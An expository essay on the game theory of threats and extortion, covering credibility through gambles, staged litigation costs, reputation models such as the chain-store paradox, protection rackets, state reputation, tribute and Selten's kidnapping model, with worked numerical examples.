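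Bob pays because he would lose more by holding out. Alice can gamble so often that the button would soon trigger the disaster, and he would then lose 10,000 a month, so any payment below that is better for him. Schwarz and Sonin conclude that the threatener can extract nearly everything the victim stands to lose, even though the disaster would hurt them both. The size of the payment determines how large a gamble is credible.

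| Monthly payment | Largest chance of disaster that Alice would accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 |
| 9,900 | 0.95 |

In a single encounter, a bigger demand made the threat harder to use because Bob needed more convincing before he would pay. Here, a bigger demand also gives Alice more to win back by gambling, so she will accept worse odds. A button that is certain to go off fails in every row because it leaves her nothing to collect afterwards.

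Schwarz and Sonin infer that a nuclear weapon may be less useful for extracting concessions than an air force that could do similar damage with conventional bombs. They apply the same reasoning to a manager who can punish workers only by firing them. A worker then has to do just enough that keeping him is as attractive to the manager as firing him. A manager who can also impose small penalties can get more effort.

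### One equilibrium among many

The equilibrium in which Bob pays is one of many. In another, he never pays and Alice never gambles. If she did gamble, he would still refuse, so the risk would bring her no money. Both equilibria are subgame perfect. Whether Alice gets 9,000 a month, 1,000 or nothing depends on what each of them expects the other to do after a missed payment.

In some of the equilibria, the disaster can happen even when both sides follow the plan. Schwarz and Sonin describe one in which the victim stops paying for a month every year, the threatener then risks the disaster, and payments resume. Neither side can skip its part, because if the threatener doesn't take the risk, the victim stops paying for good, and if the victim keeps paying through the month, both switch to an equilibrium with much higher payments.

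They suggest that the conflict between the British government and the Irish Republican Army may have followed this pattern. The IRA's attacks usually killed relatively few people but could have killed many more, and the government slowly made concessions. This is weak evidence for the model, because the model has so many equilibria that it could also fit a government that conceded nothing or conceded without any attacks.

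Their other historical case is closer to the button game. Chevalier d'Eon was a French diplomat in London under Louis XV. After he fell out with his ambassador, his superiors told him to resign and come home. He had a copy of correspondence so secret that the ambassador didn't know it existed, including evidence that the king was preparing to invade Britain. He threatened to reveal it unless he received money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything could have made him the most despised traitor in both countries, and the French court did not take his demands seriously.

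D'Eon then published a pamphlet containing small pieces of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest. France let him stay and gave him an allowance. Schwarz and Sonin treat the pamphlet as brinkmanship, because any hint might have led the English to suspect that he kept secret papers outside the embassy and to try to steal them. It was also a limited punishment, since each leak was itself harmful. The pamphlet may have worked mainly by convincing the king that d'Eon was reckless enough to publish everything, which would make it a costly signal. The episode shows that a threat too damaging to carry out in full can succeed after the person making it carries out a small part, but it doesn't let us tell these explanations apart.

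### Lawsuits that cost more than they can win

A threat can also become credible in stages without relying on chance, if the threatener pays the cost of carrying it out in instalments. In 1996 the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk used this to explain why defendants pay to settle lawsuits that would lose the plaintiff money in court. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) set out his example in *Advantage Defendant* before criticizing it. A plaintiff expects a court to award 100, but going to judgment would cost each side 140. If the plaintiff had to spend the 140 all at once, he would never sue, and the defendant would offer nothing.

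Now let each side pay its costs in two halves of 70, with a chance to settle before each. Suppose both have spent the first half. Finishing the case will cost the plaintiff 70 more and bring him 100, so he will go on and gain 30. The defendant would lose 170, made up of the 100 and another 70 in costs. Any settlement between 30 and 170 is better for both than going on. Bebchuk assumes that one side, chosen at random with equal odds, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the settlement is either 170 or 30 and averages 100.

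Before either side has spent anything, the plaintiff can therefore expect to spend 70 and then settle for 100, so he would start the case, and the defendant knows it. If they don't settle now, the plaintiff will gain 30 and the defendant will lose 170, so the average settlement is again 100. The plaintiff gets as much as the court would have awarded him, and neither side spends anything on litigation.

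This works because money already spent no longer counts against continuing. Each stage has to cost less than the settlement the plaintiff expects after it. A plaintiff could therefore credibly begin a case with ten stages of 90 each, which would cost 900 in total to win 100.

Alice can't make her threat credible by splitting its cost into steps. Once the plaintiff has only 70 left to spend, finishing is worthwhile because it wins him a judgment of 100. Pressing the button never brings Alice any money, so if she split her 500 dollars into ten instalments, she would still refuse to pay the last one, and Bob would know this at every earlier stage.

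Schwartz and Wickelgren object to the take-it-or-leave-it offers. In real negotiations, a plaintiff who makes an offer has to wait for the answer, and the defendant can counter with 30 instead of accepting or refusing. The plaintiff then has no reason to go to court, because going to court is also worth 30 to him. If he asks for more, the defendant can repeat the offer of 30, and has no reason to raise it because it already keeps the plaintiff out of court. So the settlement after the first stage is 30, not 100. The plaintiff wouldn't spend 70 to get a settlement of 30, so he doesn't start the case and the defendant pays nothing.

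They argue that defendants can use instalments but plaintiffs can't. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and a defence that costs each side 140 would reduce it to 100. If both pay in halves, then after the first half the plaintiff can gain only 30 by going on (100 minus the remaining 70), so the defendant can settle for 30. The defendant is therefore willing to spend 70 to cut the bill from 200 to 30. The plaintiff foresees that he would spend 70 to get 30, and drops the claim. Each step the defendant takes makes court less attractive to the plaintiff, whereas the plaintiff's spending does nothing to reduce what the defendant can offer him.

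*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009), a later review, still lists divisible costs among the reasons such suits can succeed. Schwartz and Wickelgren are right that Bebchuk's result depends on the bargaining rules, but so does theirs. Their result requires that waiting costs the defendant nothing, which may not be true of a firm that can't raise money while a case is pending. Such a firm might pay more than 30 to end the case quickly. The example therefore shows that instalments can make a suit credible, but not how often they do.

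### Harms that happen once and risks nobody sees

Dividing a threat into pieces doesn't help much if the threatener can run out of them. Schwarz and Sonin note that the victim pays nothing in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the blackmailer can inflict harm only once, or only a fixed number of times. Suppose Alice can destroy Bob's money in ten slices of 1,000 dollars, at a cost to her of 50 dollars each. When one slice is left, destroying it would cost her 50 dollars and leave her with no threat, so she won't do it and Bob won't pay to prevent it. When two are left, destroying one would leave her with only the last slice, which she can't credibly threaten to destroy, so she won't destroy that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier slice. If Bob doesn't think ten steps ahead, he might still pay after losing one or two.

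A blackmailer with a single photograph is in a worse position, because he loses his hold over the victim as soon as he publishes it. He can use chance instead of small steps, for example by leaving the photograph where a journalist might find it and retrieving it the next day. But he must be able to repeat the gamble indefinitely. If he could do it only ten times, the tenth attempt would be as pointless as Alice's last slice.

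The victim also has to see the gamble. Alice would rather not run any risk, so if Bob can't watch the wheel, she does better not to spin it and to tell him that she did and got lucky. Bob can't tell a lucky spin from no spin, so he has no reason to believe her. Schwarz and Sonin's result depends on the assumption that each side can observe everything the other has done.

If Bob doesn't know the odds, each safe spin makes Alice's threat less frightening, even if he sees the wheel turn. Schelling argued that a target who defies a risky threat and comes through unharmed has learned little, like someone who survives one round of Russian roulette, which is true when the number of bullets is known. Suppose Bob thinks the wheel is equally likely to be a dummy or to have a 20% chance of pressing the button. He would then put the risk of the first spin at 10%. After five spins without a disaster,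 he should put the risk of the next one at about 5%. Even if the wheel is genuine and Alice has run a real risk five times, her threat would be about half as frightening as when she began.

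## Reputation and the other people watching

Pressing the button gets Alice nothing from Bob, but it may get her something from people who hear about it. Suppose she plans to make the same demand of nineteen others, who will all know how she treated him. Pressing costs her 500 dollars, so she comes out ahead only if it raises what she can expect to collect from them by more than that. Each of the nineteen would have to become only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to pay. If just one person were watching, his chance of paying would have to rise by more than 50 points.

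This calculation holds only if the others learn something from Bob's ruin. If they are already certain that Alice cares only about money, they seem to have nothing to learn from it.

### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes an imaginary chain with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If he does, the chain can share the market with him or start a price war that hurts both. Most people would expect the chain to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

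Backward induction gives a different answer, which also applies to Alice and her twenty targets. After the twentieth target she has nobody left to impress, so she won't press if he refuses, whatever she did to the others. He therefore refuses. The nineteenth target knows that nothing Alice does to him can change what the twentieth will do, so pressing him would only cost her 500 dollars. He refuses too, and by the same reasoning so does every target before him. The result would be the same with a thousand targets.

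The conclusion is hard to accept for the later stages, when Alice might have ruined eighteen people in a row and the nineteenth would still expect her to leave him alone. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explain that everyone is certain of Alice's payoffs, and certain that everyone else is certain, so her past behaviour can't change anyone's forecast. Selten found the clash between plausible behaviour and the theory disturbing, and thought that explaining how people really act would take a theory of limited rationality.

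The argument works only if there is a last target and everyone knows who it is. If the supply of targets is endless, Milgrom and Roberts easily find an equilibrium in which the threat is credible, but they also find many other equilibria, so the result doesn't tell Bob what to expect.

### A small chance that Alice enjoys it

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, also assumed a last target, but their competitors are no longer certain what the chain wants and think there is a small chance that it likes price wars.

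In the button game, let *v* be the probability that Alice is vengeful and would happily press after any refusal. The vengeful Alice enjoys punishing only refusals, so paying still protects her targets. The ordinary Alice loses 500 dollars by pressing. Kreps and Wilson define *b* as what the competitor gains by entering unopposed, divided by what a price war would cost him. For Bob, this is *d*/*h*, or 0.1. They define *a* as the value to the chain of being left alone, divided by the cost of a fight. For Alice, this is *d*/*k*, or 2. Kreps and Wilson's main result covers every case in which *a* is above 1.

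The last target is easy. Only a vengeful Alice would press on him, so he pays if *v* is above 0.1, his critical risk.

Suppose the second-to-last target refuses while *v* is below 0.1. An ordinary Alice can't have a fixed plan. If she always pressed, the last target would learn nothing about her from it and would refuse anyway, so she would have wasted 500 dollars. If she never pressed, the last target would take pressing as proof that she was vengeful and would pay, so she would want to press after all. In equilibrium she presses just often enough that the last target, after seeing her press, puts *v* at exactly 0.1. He is then indifferent between paying and refusing, and he pays half the time, which on average earns her back the 500 dollars.

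By Bayes' rule, his new estimate is the old *v* divided by the overall chance that Alice presses. For the result to be 0.1, that overall chance has to be *v*/0.1, or ten times *v*. The target with one person after him therefore faces a risk of 10*v*, and he pays if this is above 0.1, which means if *v* is above 0.01. With two people after him, the same step gives a risk of *v*/0.01 and a threshold of 0.001. In general, a target pays when

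*v* > (*d*/*h*)ⁿ = 0.1ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of targets left, counting himself. This is Kreps and Wilson's threshold *b*ⁿ with Alice's numbers in it.

The table tracks a list of twenty targets who initially think there is a 1 in 500 chance that Alice is vengeful (*v* = 0.002).

| Target | Chance that Alice presses if he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 17th | 100% | Pays |
| 18th | 20% | Pays |
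| 19th | 2% | Refuses |
| 20th, after Alice pressed on the 19th | 10% | Pays half the time |
| 20th, after Alice let the 19th go | 0% | Refuses |

An ordinary Alice collects 18,000 dollars before anyone refuses. The first target is almost sure that she would hate to press, and just as sure that she would do it anyway. If she let him off, everyone would know that she was ordinary, and she would lose the next seventeen payments. Pressing is therefore her best choice if he refuses, so her threat passes the test that it failed when Bob was the only target. The threat works even if the first target thinks she is sane, as long as he believes that later targets can't quite rule out that she is mad.

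Even that condition can be weakened. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with noticing that reputation can still matter when every target knows that Alice is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure the others know it. Bob then expects her to press in order to influence people who might still have doubts. Milgrom and Roberts base their own model on a different doubt, about whether the firm is following a fixed rule such as "always fight" or "always share". As these doubts shrink towards zero, a fight still has a substantial chance of deterring the next competitor, but fights become vanishingly rare.

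The audience may also be Bob himself. Kreps and Wilson get the same equilibrium when one competitor faces the chain repeatedly, so a single victim who owes a monthly payment can take the place of all twenty targets. If Alice is also unsure about Bob, who may want a reputation for refusing, the game becomes a contest in which both may take losses while each waits for the other to give in.

Impatience can destroy the effect. Suppose Alice values a dollar from the next target at less than a third of a dollar today, and discounts the payment from each later target by the same factor again. Even an endless series of 1,000-dollar payments is then worth less to her than 500 dollars now, so she backs down at the first refusal, and her targets know she will.

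The result also depends on how the audience interprets a fight. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, the last competitor takes a price war as a sign of weakness, so even a chain that likes fighting avoids one. The basic definition of equilibrium allows this, but Kreps and Wilson rule it out by requiring "plausible" beliefs, under which fighting never makes a chain look less tough than giving way would. The course of play is then unique, except at borderline values of the initial doubt. The requirement seems reasonable for a price war or a burnt shop, but less reasonable for a government, whose enemies might see a small war as a desperate attempt to look strong.

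Milgrom and Roberts point to shipping lines that sent cut-price "fighting ships" against new competitors, and to IBM's aggressive response to firms that made equipment compatible with its computers. They concede that it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines cut prices with future competitors in mind.

### Letting the price follow the fear

If Alice demands a fixed 1,000 dollars and has only two targets, a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is vengeful earns her nothing on average, because it is below the threshold of 0.01. Dal Bó and colleagues let the threatener choose the price and find that any chance that the threatener is vengeful, however small, then earns money, even with two targets.

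We can reconstruct their formula with Alice's numbers. The last target will pay up to 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 dollars. If the target before him refuses, pressing is worth the 500 dollars it costs an ordinary Alice only if it raises the last payment to 500, so the last target's estimate of *v* must rise to 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance that she presses is 0.001/0.05, or 2%, so the earlier target will pay up to 200 dollars. As the list of targets gets longer, the amount the early ones will pay rises quickly.

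| Targets still to come | Most that this target will pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 10,000 |

So with four targets, Alice collects 14,410 dollars from a suspicion that is 99.9% likely to be false. That figure is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that she knows exactly what her targets believe and charges each one the most he will pay. If she thinks the doubt is one in 500 when it is really one in 1,000, she asks too much and is refused.

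The side making the threat can also be the one that pays. Suppose a lobby wants permits from two officials, each of whom would normally want a bribe of 300 dollars to overcome his scruples. If the lobby backs its offer with the same threat, the official who decides first will sign for 100 dollars and the other for 290. If the threat were frightening enough, the official would sign and pay the lobby as well. In this model a lobby and a mafia differ in how much harm they can do and how much it costs them. Dal Bó and colleagues use the model to explain why bribes often look tiny compared with the favours they buy, a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock had raised. They also suggest that activist groups advertise their leaders' records of direct action because a feared leader raises *v* before the group makes its first demand.

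Some targets always refuse, as an honest official might, and the threatener then has to punish them to protect its reputation. This reasoning has been applied to Thomas Maloney, a corrupt judge in Cook County, Illinois. Two men he had sentenced to death, William Bracy and Roger Collins, sought a new trial because Maloney had taken bribes in other cases. In a 1996 opinion, Judge Richard Posner wrote that having an incentive to favour the prosecution didn't show that Maloney favoured it more than he would have anyway. The legal scholar Ian Ayres criticized Posner's argument in 1997, arguing that a judge who takes bribes gains by being harsh to defendants who don't pay, since later defendants will then pay more.

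Dal Bó and colleagues' model shows that harsh sentences can be a rational investment, even for a judge with few cases left. They go too far in claiming that it settles the matter in Ayres's favour and that courts should review a bribe-taking judge's past trials. Posner was asking what one particular judge had done. Ayres was discussing defendants who had never talked about a bribe, whereas the model's judge punishes people who refuse to pay one. If the next defendant doesn't believe that the last one had the chance to pay, a heavy sentence won't give him a reason to pay.

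### Audiences that can walk away

In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an audience helps some threats and ruins others. He uses "brinksmanship" to mean threatening to wreck a deal that would benefit both sides unless the other side offers better terms, which differs from the usual sense of creating a shared risk.

Armstrong argues that an extortionist with twenty targets gains when one of them resists, because carrying out that threat pressures the other nineteen to pay. The extortionist may even hope for a refusal. With Alice's numbers, punishing a refusal leaves her 1,500 dollars worse off than being paid (the lost 1,000 plus the 500 for pressing), so she should hope for one only if it raises the other nineteen payments by about 80 dollars each. That might happen if the others would otherwise haggle or delay, but if they would all pay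 in full anyway, she would much rather nobody refused.

A negotiator who wrecks a deal shows that he means what he says, but other people then avoid dealing with him or offer him less. Armstrong examines what this implies for different numbers of threateners and targets.

| Threateners | Targets | Extortion | Threatening to wreck a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Depends on the individuals | Much the same as extortion |
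| One | Many | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many | One | The target gains by resisting | Even less effective |
| Many | Many | Several stable patterns possible | Ineffective |

His example of one against one is the United States and the Soviet Union, and his example of one target with many threateners is a government facing many potential hostage-takers.

In the comments, one reader objected that they saw no difference between the two kinds of threat, since the payoffs look the same, and cited Walmart, which had done well by dealing only with suppliers who accepted very low prices. Armstrong replied that a small supplier with only one possible buyer can't afford to walk away, so the Walmart case is closer to extortion. Another reader pointed out that a blackmailer with a set of photographs can release one to convince the same victim, with no audience. A third noted that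 France has paid ransoms while Israel has sent commandos, although both face many potential kidnappers.

The Walmart exchange shows that the argument depends on whether driving people away helps the person making the threat. A reputation for price wars helps Kreps and Wilson's chain store because it wants potential competitors to stay away, but a negotiator needs people to come to him. Alice is in the chain's position as long as her targets can't escape the button. If they could move their money out of its reach for 300 dollars, her reputation would give them a reason to do so, and she would collect nothing.

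### Protection rackets and impostors

Protection rackets have the audience that the theory requires, since the shopkeepers on a street know each other and mostly can't leave. The sociologist Diego Gambetta noticed that a mafia's reputation lets impostors demand money in its name, even if they can't or won't punish anyone. If real mafiosi always punished refusals, a shopkeeper with Bob's losses should pay any stranger with more than a 10% chance of being genuine, which means he should pay even if there are nearly nine impostors for each real mafioso.

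Alastair Smith and Federico Varese modeled this as a formal game in 2001, and *The Extortion Relationship* (2016) summarizes their results. When the police are usually present, shopkeepers refuse everyone and impostors don't try. When the police are usually absent and most extortionists are genuine, shopkeepers pay everyone, so they never find out who is an impostor. Violence is common only between these extremes, where shopkeepers sometimes risk refusing. If the game has two rounds, it also has an equilibrium in which impostors punish refusals, because a beating in the first round can lead to payment in the second.

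Violence is therefore a sign of incomplete control. A mafia that has driven out the impostors and faces few police doesn't need violence until a change in policing or in the size of the demand makes people test it again. The table for Alice's twenty targets shows the same pattern, with no pressing until her hold begins to weaken. Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, find that gangs may become more active in response to more policing, so it doesn't necessarily reduce extortion.

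*The Extortion Relationship* also measures how much the audience contributes, using a computer simulation of 1,000 shopkeepers scattered over a grid. Each earns about 500 a month, and extortionists demand 100. Punishment could cost a shopkeeper 1,000,000, so his critical risk, the chance of punishment above which he is better off paying, is only 0.0001. After a punishment he puts the chance at 1, then divides it by 1.1 at every step until the next one. Without another punishment, his estimate takes about a hundred steps to fall to the critical risk.

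In the basic version, only the victim learns from a punishment. If each punishment costs the mafia 1,000, or ten monthly payments, the mafia runs out of money and every shopkeeper refuses to pay. In the other version, shopkeepers also learn from punishments near them. At the same cost, they all still refuse if they can see only one or two squares away, but some start to pay at three squares, and more do as they see farther. The impostors benefit from this while the mafiosi pay for all the violence, and after 1,000 steps the impostors were on average between 1.2 and 101.7 times as rich as the mafiosi.

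The simulation supports the idea that a racket needs its punishments to frighten other victims as well as the person punished. It doesn't test whether people learn from their neighbours, because the programmed rule makes seeing a punishment as frightening as suffering one. Real mafiosi in the simulation also punish whenever they have the money, so their willingness is never in doubt. The researchers ran the simulation only once for each combination of settings, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

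### Whether states have reputations

Governments have often defended wars over places of little value by saying that other states were watching. In a 1996 book about crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer doubted that fighting for this reason works. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponents welcome the retreat, so they attribute it to circumstances and don't conclude that the rival lacks resolve.

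Daryl Press looked for the effects of reputation in the records of European crises in the 1930s and of the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers based their predictions of what an opponent would do on whether it had backed down before. Like Mercer, he thought that power and the interests at stake explained crises much better than reputation did.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object to treating reputation and interests as competing explanations, because past actions affect what observers think a state's interests are. Kreps and Wilson's model supports this view, since Alice's reputation in the model is only her targets' belief about what she gains from pressing. A leader who says "they will fight because they care about this city" may have learned how much they care from an earlier crisis over the same city.

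Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also object to the evidence. Press studied crises that had already begun, but a state with a frightening reputation may face fewer crises in the first place. *What American Credibility Myth?*, their War on the Rocks article for general readers, argues that the sceptics' method creates an unintended bias. Their statistical study looks at which states become targets of new disputes, and finds that past behaviour is closely related to later challenges.

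Press examines the reasons that leaders gave each other once a crisis was under way, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measure whether a crisis started. Both findings could be true if reputation mainly affects whom a government dares to challenge, and the details of the dispute matter more once a crisis begins. One weakness of the statistical evidence is that a state that backs down may be weak or indifferent in ways that its neighbours can see but a dataset doesn't capture. They may challenge it again for those reasons rather than because it backed down.

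Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite studies of other kinds of reputation. Governments that make concessions to separatists face more challenges afterwards. Their article in War on the Rocks adds that states which honour their alliances get better terms from new allies. These findings show that governments keep track of each other's conduct. They are less relevant to Alice's problem, since the separatist case concerns a reputation for refusing and the alliance case concerns a reputation for keeping promises.

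In a reply in War on the Rocks, one of the sceptics they had criticized accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries. But the same writer's research on compellent threats didn't fit the claim that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another. Paul Huth concluded in a 1997 review that reputations matter most within the same region or against the same adversary, and later studies have mostly found effects in disputes with some link to the earlier one. We would expect this if observers are learning about interests, because a state's interest in one region is weak evidence of its interest in another.

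Goldfien, Joseph and McManus write in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and that leaders have them as well as states. They argue that a leader's choices at home may matter as much as past foreign policy. They cite a congressional aide's report that Soviet officials were impressed when Ronald Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981, though this doesn't mean the officials were more willing to back down.

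For a government deciding whether to fight, the size of reputation's effect matters more than whether the effect exists. Suppose a war would bring losses of 100 and lower the chance of a further challenge from 10% to 8% a year for twenty years, and each challenge brings losses of 200. The better reputation would then prevent average losses of 4 a year, or 80 in total. A good statistical study might detect that effect, but fighting for it would still leave the government 20 worse off. The benefit also comes only from observers who think the next dispute resembles this one, and if Huth is right, there may be few of them.

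## Whether paying ends the threat

In her message, Alice threatens to press the button if Bob refuses to pay and promises to leave him alone if he pays. The calculation of the critical risk assumed that she would keep this promise. *Assurance* is the target's belief that the harm will not follow if it complies. Without any assurance, Bob has no reason to pay, even if he is sure that Alice will carry out her threat.

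### Two probabilities

Let *p* still be the chance that Alice presses if Bob refuses, and let *s* be the chance that she presses after he has paid. Refusing costs him *p* × *h* on average. If the button always inflicts a loss of 10,000 dollars, even on somebody with less, paying costs him *d* + *s* × *h*. He therefore does better to pay when

*p* − *s* > *d* / *h*.

The critical risk is the special case in which *s* is zero.

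| Chance of harm if Bob refuses (*p*) | Chance of harm if he pays (*s*) | Average loss if he refuses | Average loss if he pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 | Pay |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 5,000 | 4,500 | Pay |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 5,000 | 5,500 | Refuse |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 10,500 | Refuse |

With chances of 0.50 and 0.45, Bob should refuse even though he thinks Alice is quite likely to press the button. Paying 1,000 dollars would reduce the risk by only five percentage points, which is worth 500 dollars to him. If the button only wipes out whatever he has left, paying costs him 5,050 dollars on average, which is more than refusing costs. In the last row, he should refuse even though he is certain that she will carry out the threat.

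Seeming mad can backfire on Alice because it raises *s* as well as *p*. A reputation for ruining people helps her only if she spares those who pay.

She can also break her promise by asking for more money. Suppose each payment leads to another demand for 1,000 dollars with probability *g*, and Bob keeps paying. His total payments then average *d*/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5, that is 2,000 dollars, and he should start paying only if *p* is above 0.2. If *g* is 0.9, he expects to pay 10,000 dollars, as much as the button would cost him.

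### When the threatener can promise nothing

Shavell and Spier examine a threatener who can't commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays. They also assume that she can carry out the threat only once.

If pressing the button costs Alice 500 dollars, Bob can trust her promise not to press it if he pays, but not her threat to press it if he refuses. This stays true even if they meet every month forever, because pressing would also use up the button, so she couldn't recover the 500 dollars from later payments.

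Now suppose that Alice would earn 200 dollars by pressing the button, as a blackmailer might by selling a compromising photograph to a newspaper. Bob can then believe her threat to press it if he doesn't pay, but not her promise to leave it alone if he does.

Suppose Bob can pay Alice once a month for three months, and after each payment she decides whether to press. The third month is like a single encounter. She presses whether or not he pays, so he pays nothing. Alice knows this in the second month, so waiting would only get her the same 200 dollars a month later. If she is at all impatient, she presses in the second month, and Bob has no reason to pay then either. The same reasoning applies to the first month, so he pays nothing and she ruins him immediately, although both would have been better off if he could have paid her 1,000 dollars to destroy the photograph.

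If there is no last month, the threat can work. Suppose Alice and Bob both value a dollar next month at 99 cents today. If Alice expects *m* dollars every month starting next month, those payments are worth 99*m* dollars to her now. She waits if 99*m* is at least 200, so *m* must be at least about 2.02. If Bob misses a payment, she stops expecting more and presses at once. For Bob, paying *m* dollars every month starting today is like losing 100*m* dollars now, so he would rather pay than lose 10,000 dollars as long as *m* is below 100. Any steady payment between about 2 and 100 dollars a month can therefore be an equilibrium.

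Only the payments Alice still expects keep her from pressing, so money Bob has already paid doesn't protect him, and a single large payment is useless. *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025), a working paper on blackmail, also assumes that the blackmailer can't commit to not demanding more. In its equilibrium, the victim pays a premium that compensates the blackmailer for keeping the secret rather than taking the money and revealing it anyway.

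Bob has to pay Alice just 2 dollars a month to wait because we assume she can press only once. If she could press every month and earn 200 dollars each time, she would not give up anything lasting by pressing, and Bob would have to pay her about 202 dollars a month.

### Tribute

Schwarz and Sonin extend this result to wars, with payments that flow continuously and change only gradually. The victim pays just enough to make the aggressor indifferent between peace and war. If Bob were paying 50 dollars a month, he could reduce the amount a little and Alice would still rather wait than press, so he could keep reducing it until he reached the least she would accept. Under these rules, the victim gets nearly all the benefit of avoiding the harm. The threatener can do much better when payments are monthly and can jump.

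Some medieval cities bought peace with yearly contributions to stronger neighbours, and the Mongols collected modest but regular tribute. A single payment can also work if it makes an attack less profitable. In one legend, the people of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him with much less to gain by conquering the city.

More often the payment makes the aggressor stronger. Suppose war would bring the aggressor 1 a year if it received no tribute, and 1 + *c*/(1 + *c*) if it received *c* a year. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the tribute then rises towards about 1.62, where war would bring only as much as the tribute. Peace survives because the demands grow more and more slowly.

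Suppose that however much tribute an aggressor receives, war would bring it 2 units more, and that each extra unit of tribute hurts the victim more than the last. No amount of tribute will then satisfy the aggressor, and the victim may do better to fight early. Schwarz and Sonin use this reasoning to explain why rulers such as Louis XVI refused concessions that might have saved them. This may have been their motive, but rulers who underestimated the opposition would also have refused.

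### Why the demands become erratic

A victim who expects further demands can prepare for them. Choi and Thum (1998), in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, consider a corrupt official who sells a business licence and comes back a year later to charge for its renewal. By then the owner has spent money he can't recover by closing, so the official can charge him more.

As an example of the model, suppose people can earn anywhere from 0 to 100 thousand dollars a year in business, with every amount equally common, and opening a shop costs 30 thousand. The official knows this but can't tell who earns what. His best plan is to demand 27.5 thousand in the first year and 57.5 thousand in the second. Someone who earns 57.5 thousand a year breaks even, because two years' income exactly covers both bribes and the shop.

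The second demand is 30 thousand higher, which is the cost of the shop. People foresee this, so the official has to give them a matching discount at the start. If he could bind himself to charge 42.5 thousand in both years, he would collect the same total from the same number of shops, so his inability to keep a promise does no extra damage here. It would do extra damage if shops cost more than about 67 thousand. The discount would then be larger than the first bribe, so the official would have to pay people to open, and some might take his money and disappear.

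Now suppose that people can also run a market stall, which costs 20 thousand a year and requires no investment that the owner would lose by leaving. Over two years a stall costs 40 thousand, so a shop is more efficient. But a person who would only have broken even with a shop can open a stall, pay the low first bribe, keep 10 thousand and leave before the second demand. Choi and Thum call this a "fly-by-night" strategy, and it means the official can no longer rely on his original plan.

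He can't rely on any other fixed second demand either. With these numbers, he is equally well off demanding 80 thousand, which only the most successful shopkeepers will pay, or 40 thousand, which twice as many people will pay. If he always demanded 80 thousand, someone who earned 80 thousand would switch to a stall, but if he always demanded 40 thousand, more people would open shops and he would want to charge them more. In the only equilibrium, he randomly demands each amount half the time. People who could earn between 60 and 80 thousand run wasteful stalls, and people who could earn less than 60 thousand stay out of business.

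Choi and Thum infer that arbitrary demands are a normal part of repeated extortion. In their model, people invest too little because they expect the official to exploit whatever they can't take with them, and he responds to their caution with random demands. The uncertainty itself deters no one, since everyone is indifferent to risk. Earlier research had found that unpredictable bribes go together with lower foreign investment, but this may not mean that governments could attract investors by making bribes predictable.

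The paper's best historical case is simpler than its model. In 1966 South Korea's governing party asked Gulf Oil, which had invested $200 million in the country, for a $1 million campaign contribution. Four years later it asked for $10 million. The case shows a demand growing after an investment, but it doesn't show that the demand was random. The party may just have learned how much Gulf would pay.

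The model also applies to protection money. It assumes that a gang can't see what kind of business each victim has chosen, but real gangs try to find out. At the Fulton Fish Market in New York, dealers had to hire Mafia-owned companies to load their fish. The gang could then see how much each dealer sold and charge accordingly. After the city installed a regulator in 1995, loading costs fell by 70%.

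A threatener who expects to collect again has a reason to keep his first demand low. A corrupt official who may soon lose his post to another corrupt official asks for more at once, and fewer people go into business. Moving officials between posts to reduce corruption can therefore make it worse, unless the replacements are honest.

### Why kidnappers release hostages

A family usually pays a kidnapper only one ransom, so the prospect of further payments can't protect the hostage. In *A simple game model of kidnapping*, Selten (1976) found a different reason for the kidnapper to release the hostage once paid. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) set out Selten's equations and extend them in *Kidnapping model*.

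In Selten's game, the kidnapper names a ransom and the family makes an offer. An offer below the full ransom may enrage the kidnapper so much that he kills the hostage. The chance of this is

*a* × (1 − offer/ransom),

where *a* is the chance that he kills if the family offers nothing. If he stays calm, he chooses between releasing the hostage for the offer and killing the hostage. The police may catch him in either case, and a murderer is punished at least as severely as a kidnapper who released his hostage.

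In Selten's model, a kidnapper who acts rationally never kills the hostage, because killing brings him no money, troubles him and may lengthen his sentence. The family can therefore trust his promise of release. The threat to kill works only because Selten assumes that a kidnapper may act irrationally, which is one way to give the target a positive *p*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5, that the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing 240,000 dollars, and that the police catch one kidnapper in five and return the money. The most that the family will pay in full is

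*a*/(1 + *a*) × 240,000/(1 − 0.2) = 100,000 dollars.

If the kidnapper asks for 200,000 dollars, the family offers only 50,000, and the chance that he kills the hostage in anger is 37.5%. He therefore does best to ask for 100,000. If the police caught two in five kidnappers, the ransom would rise to about 133,000, because the family would have a better chance of getting its money back, but kidnapping would pay less on average.

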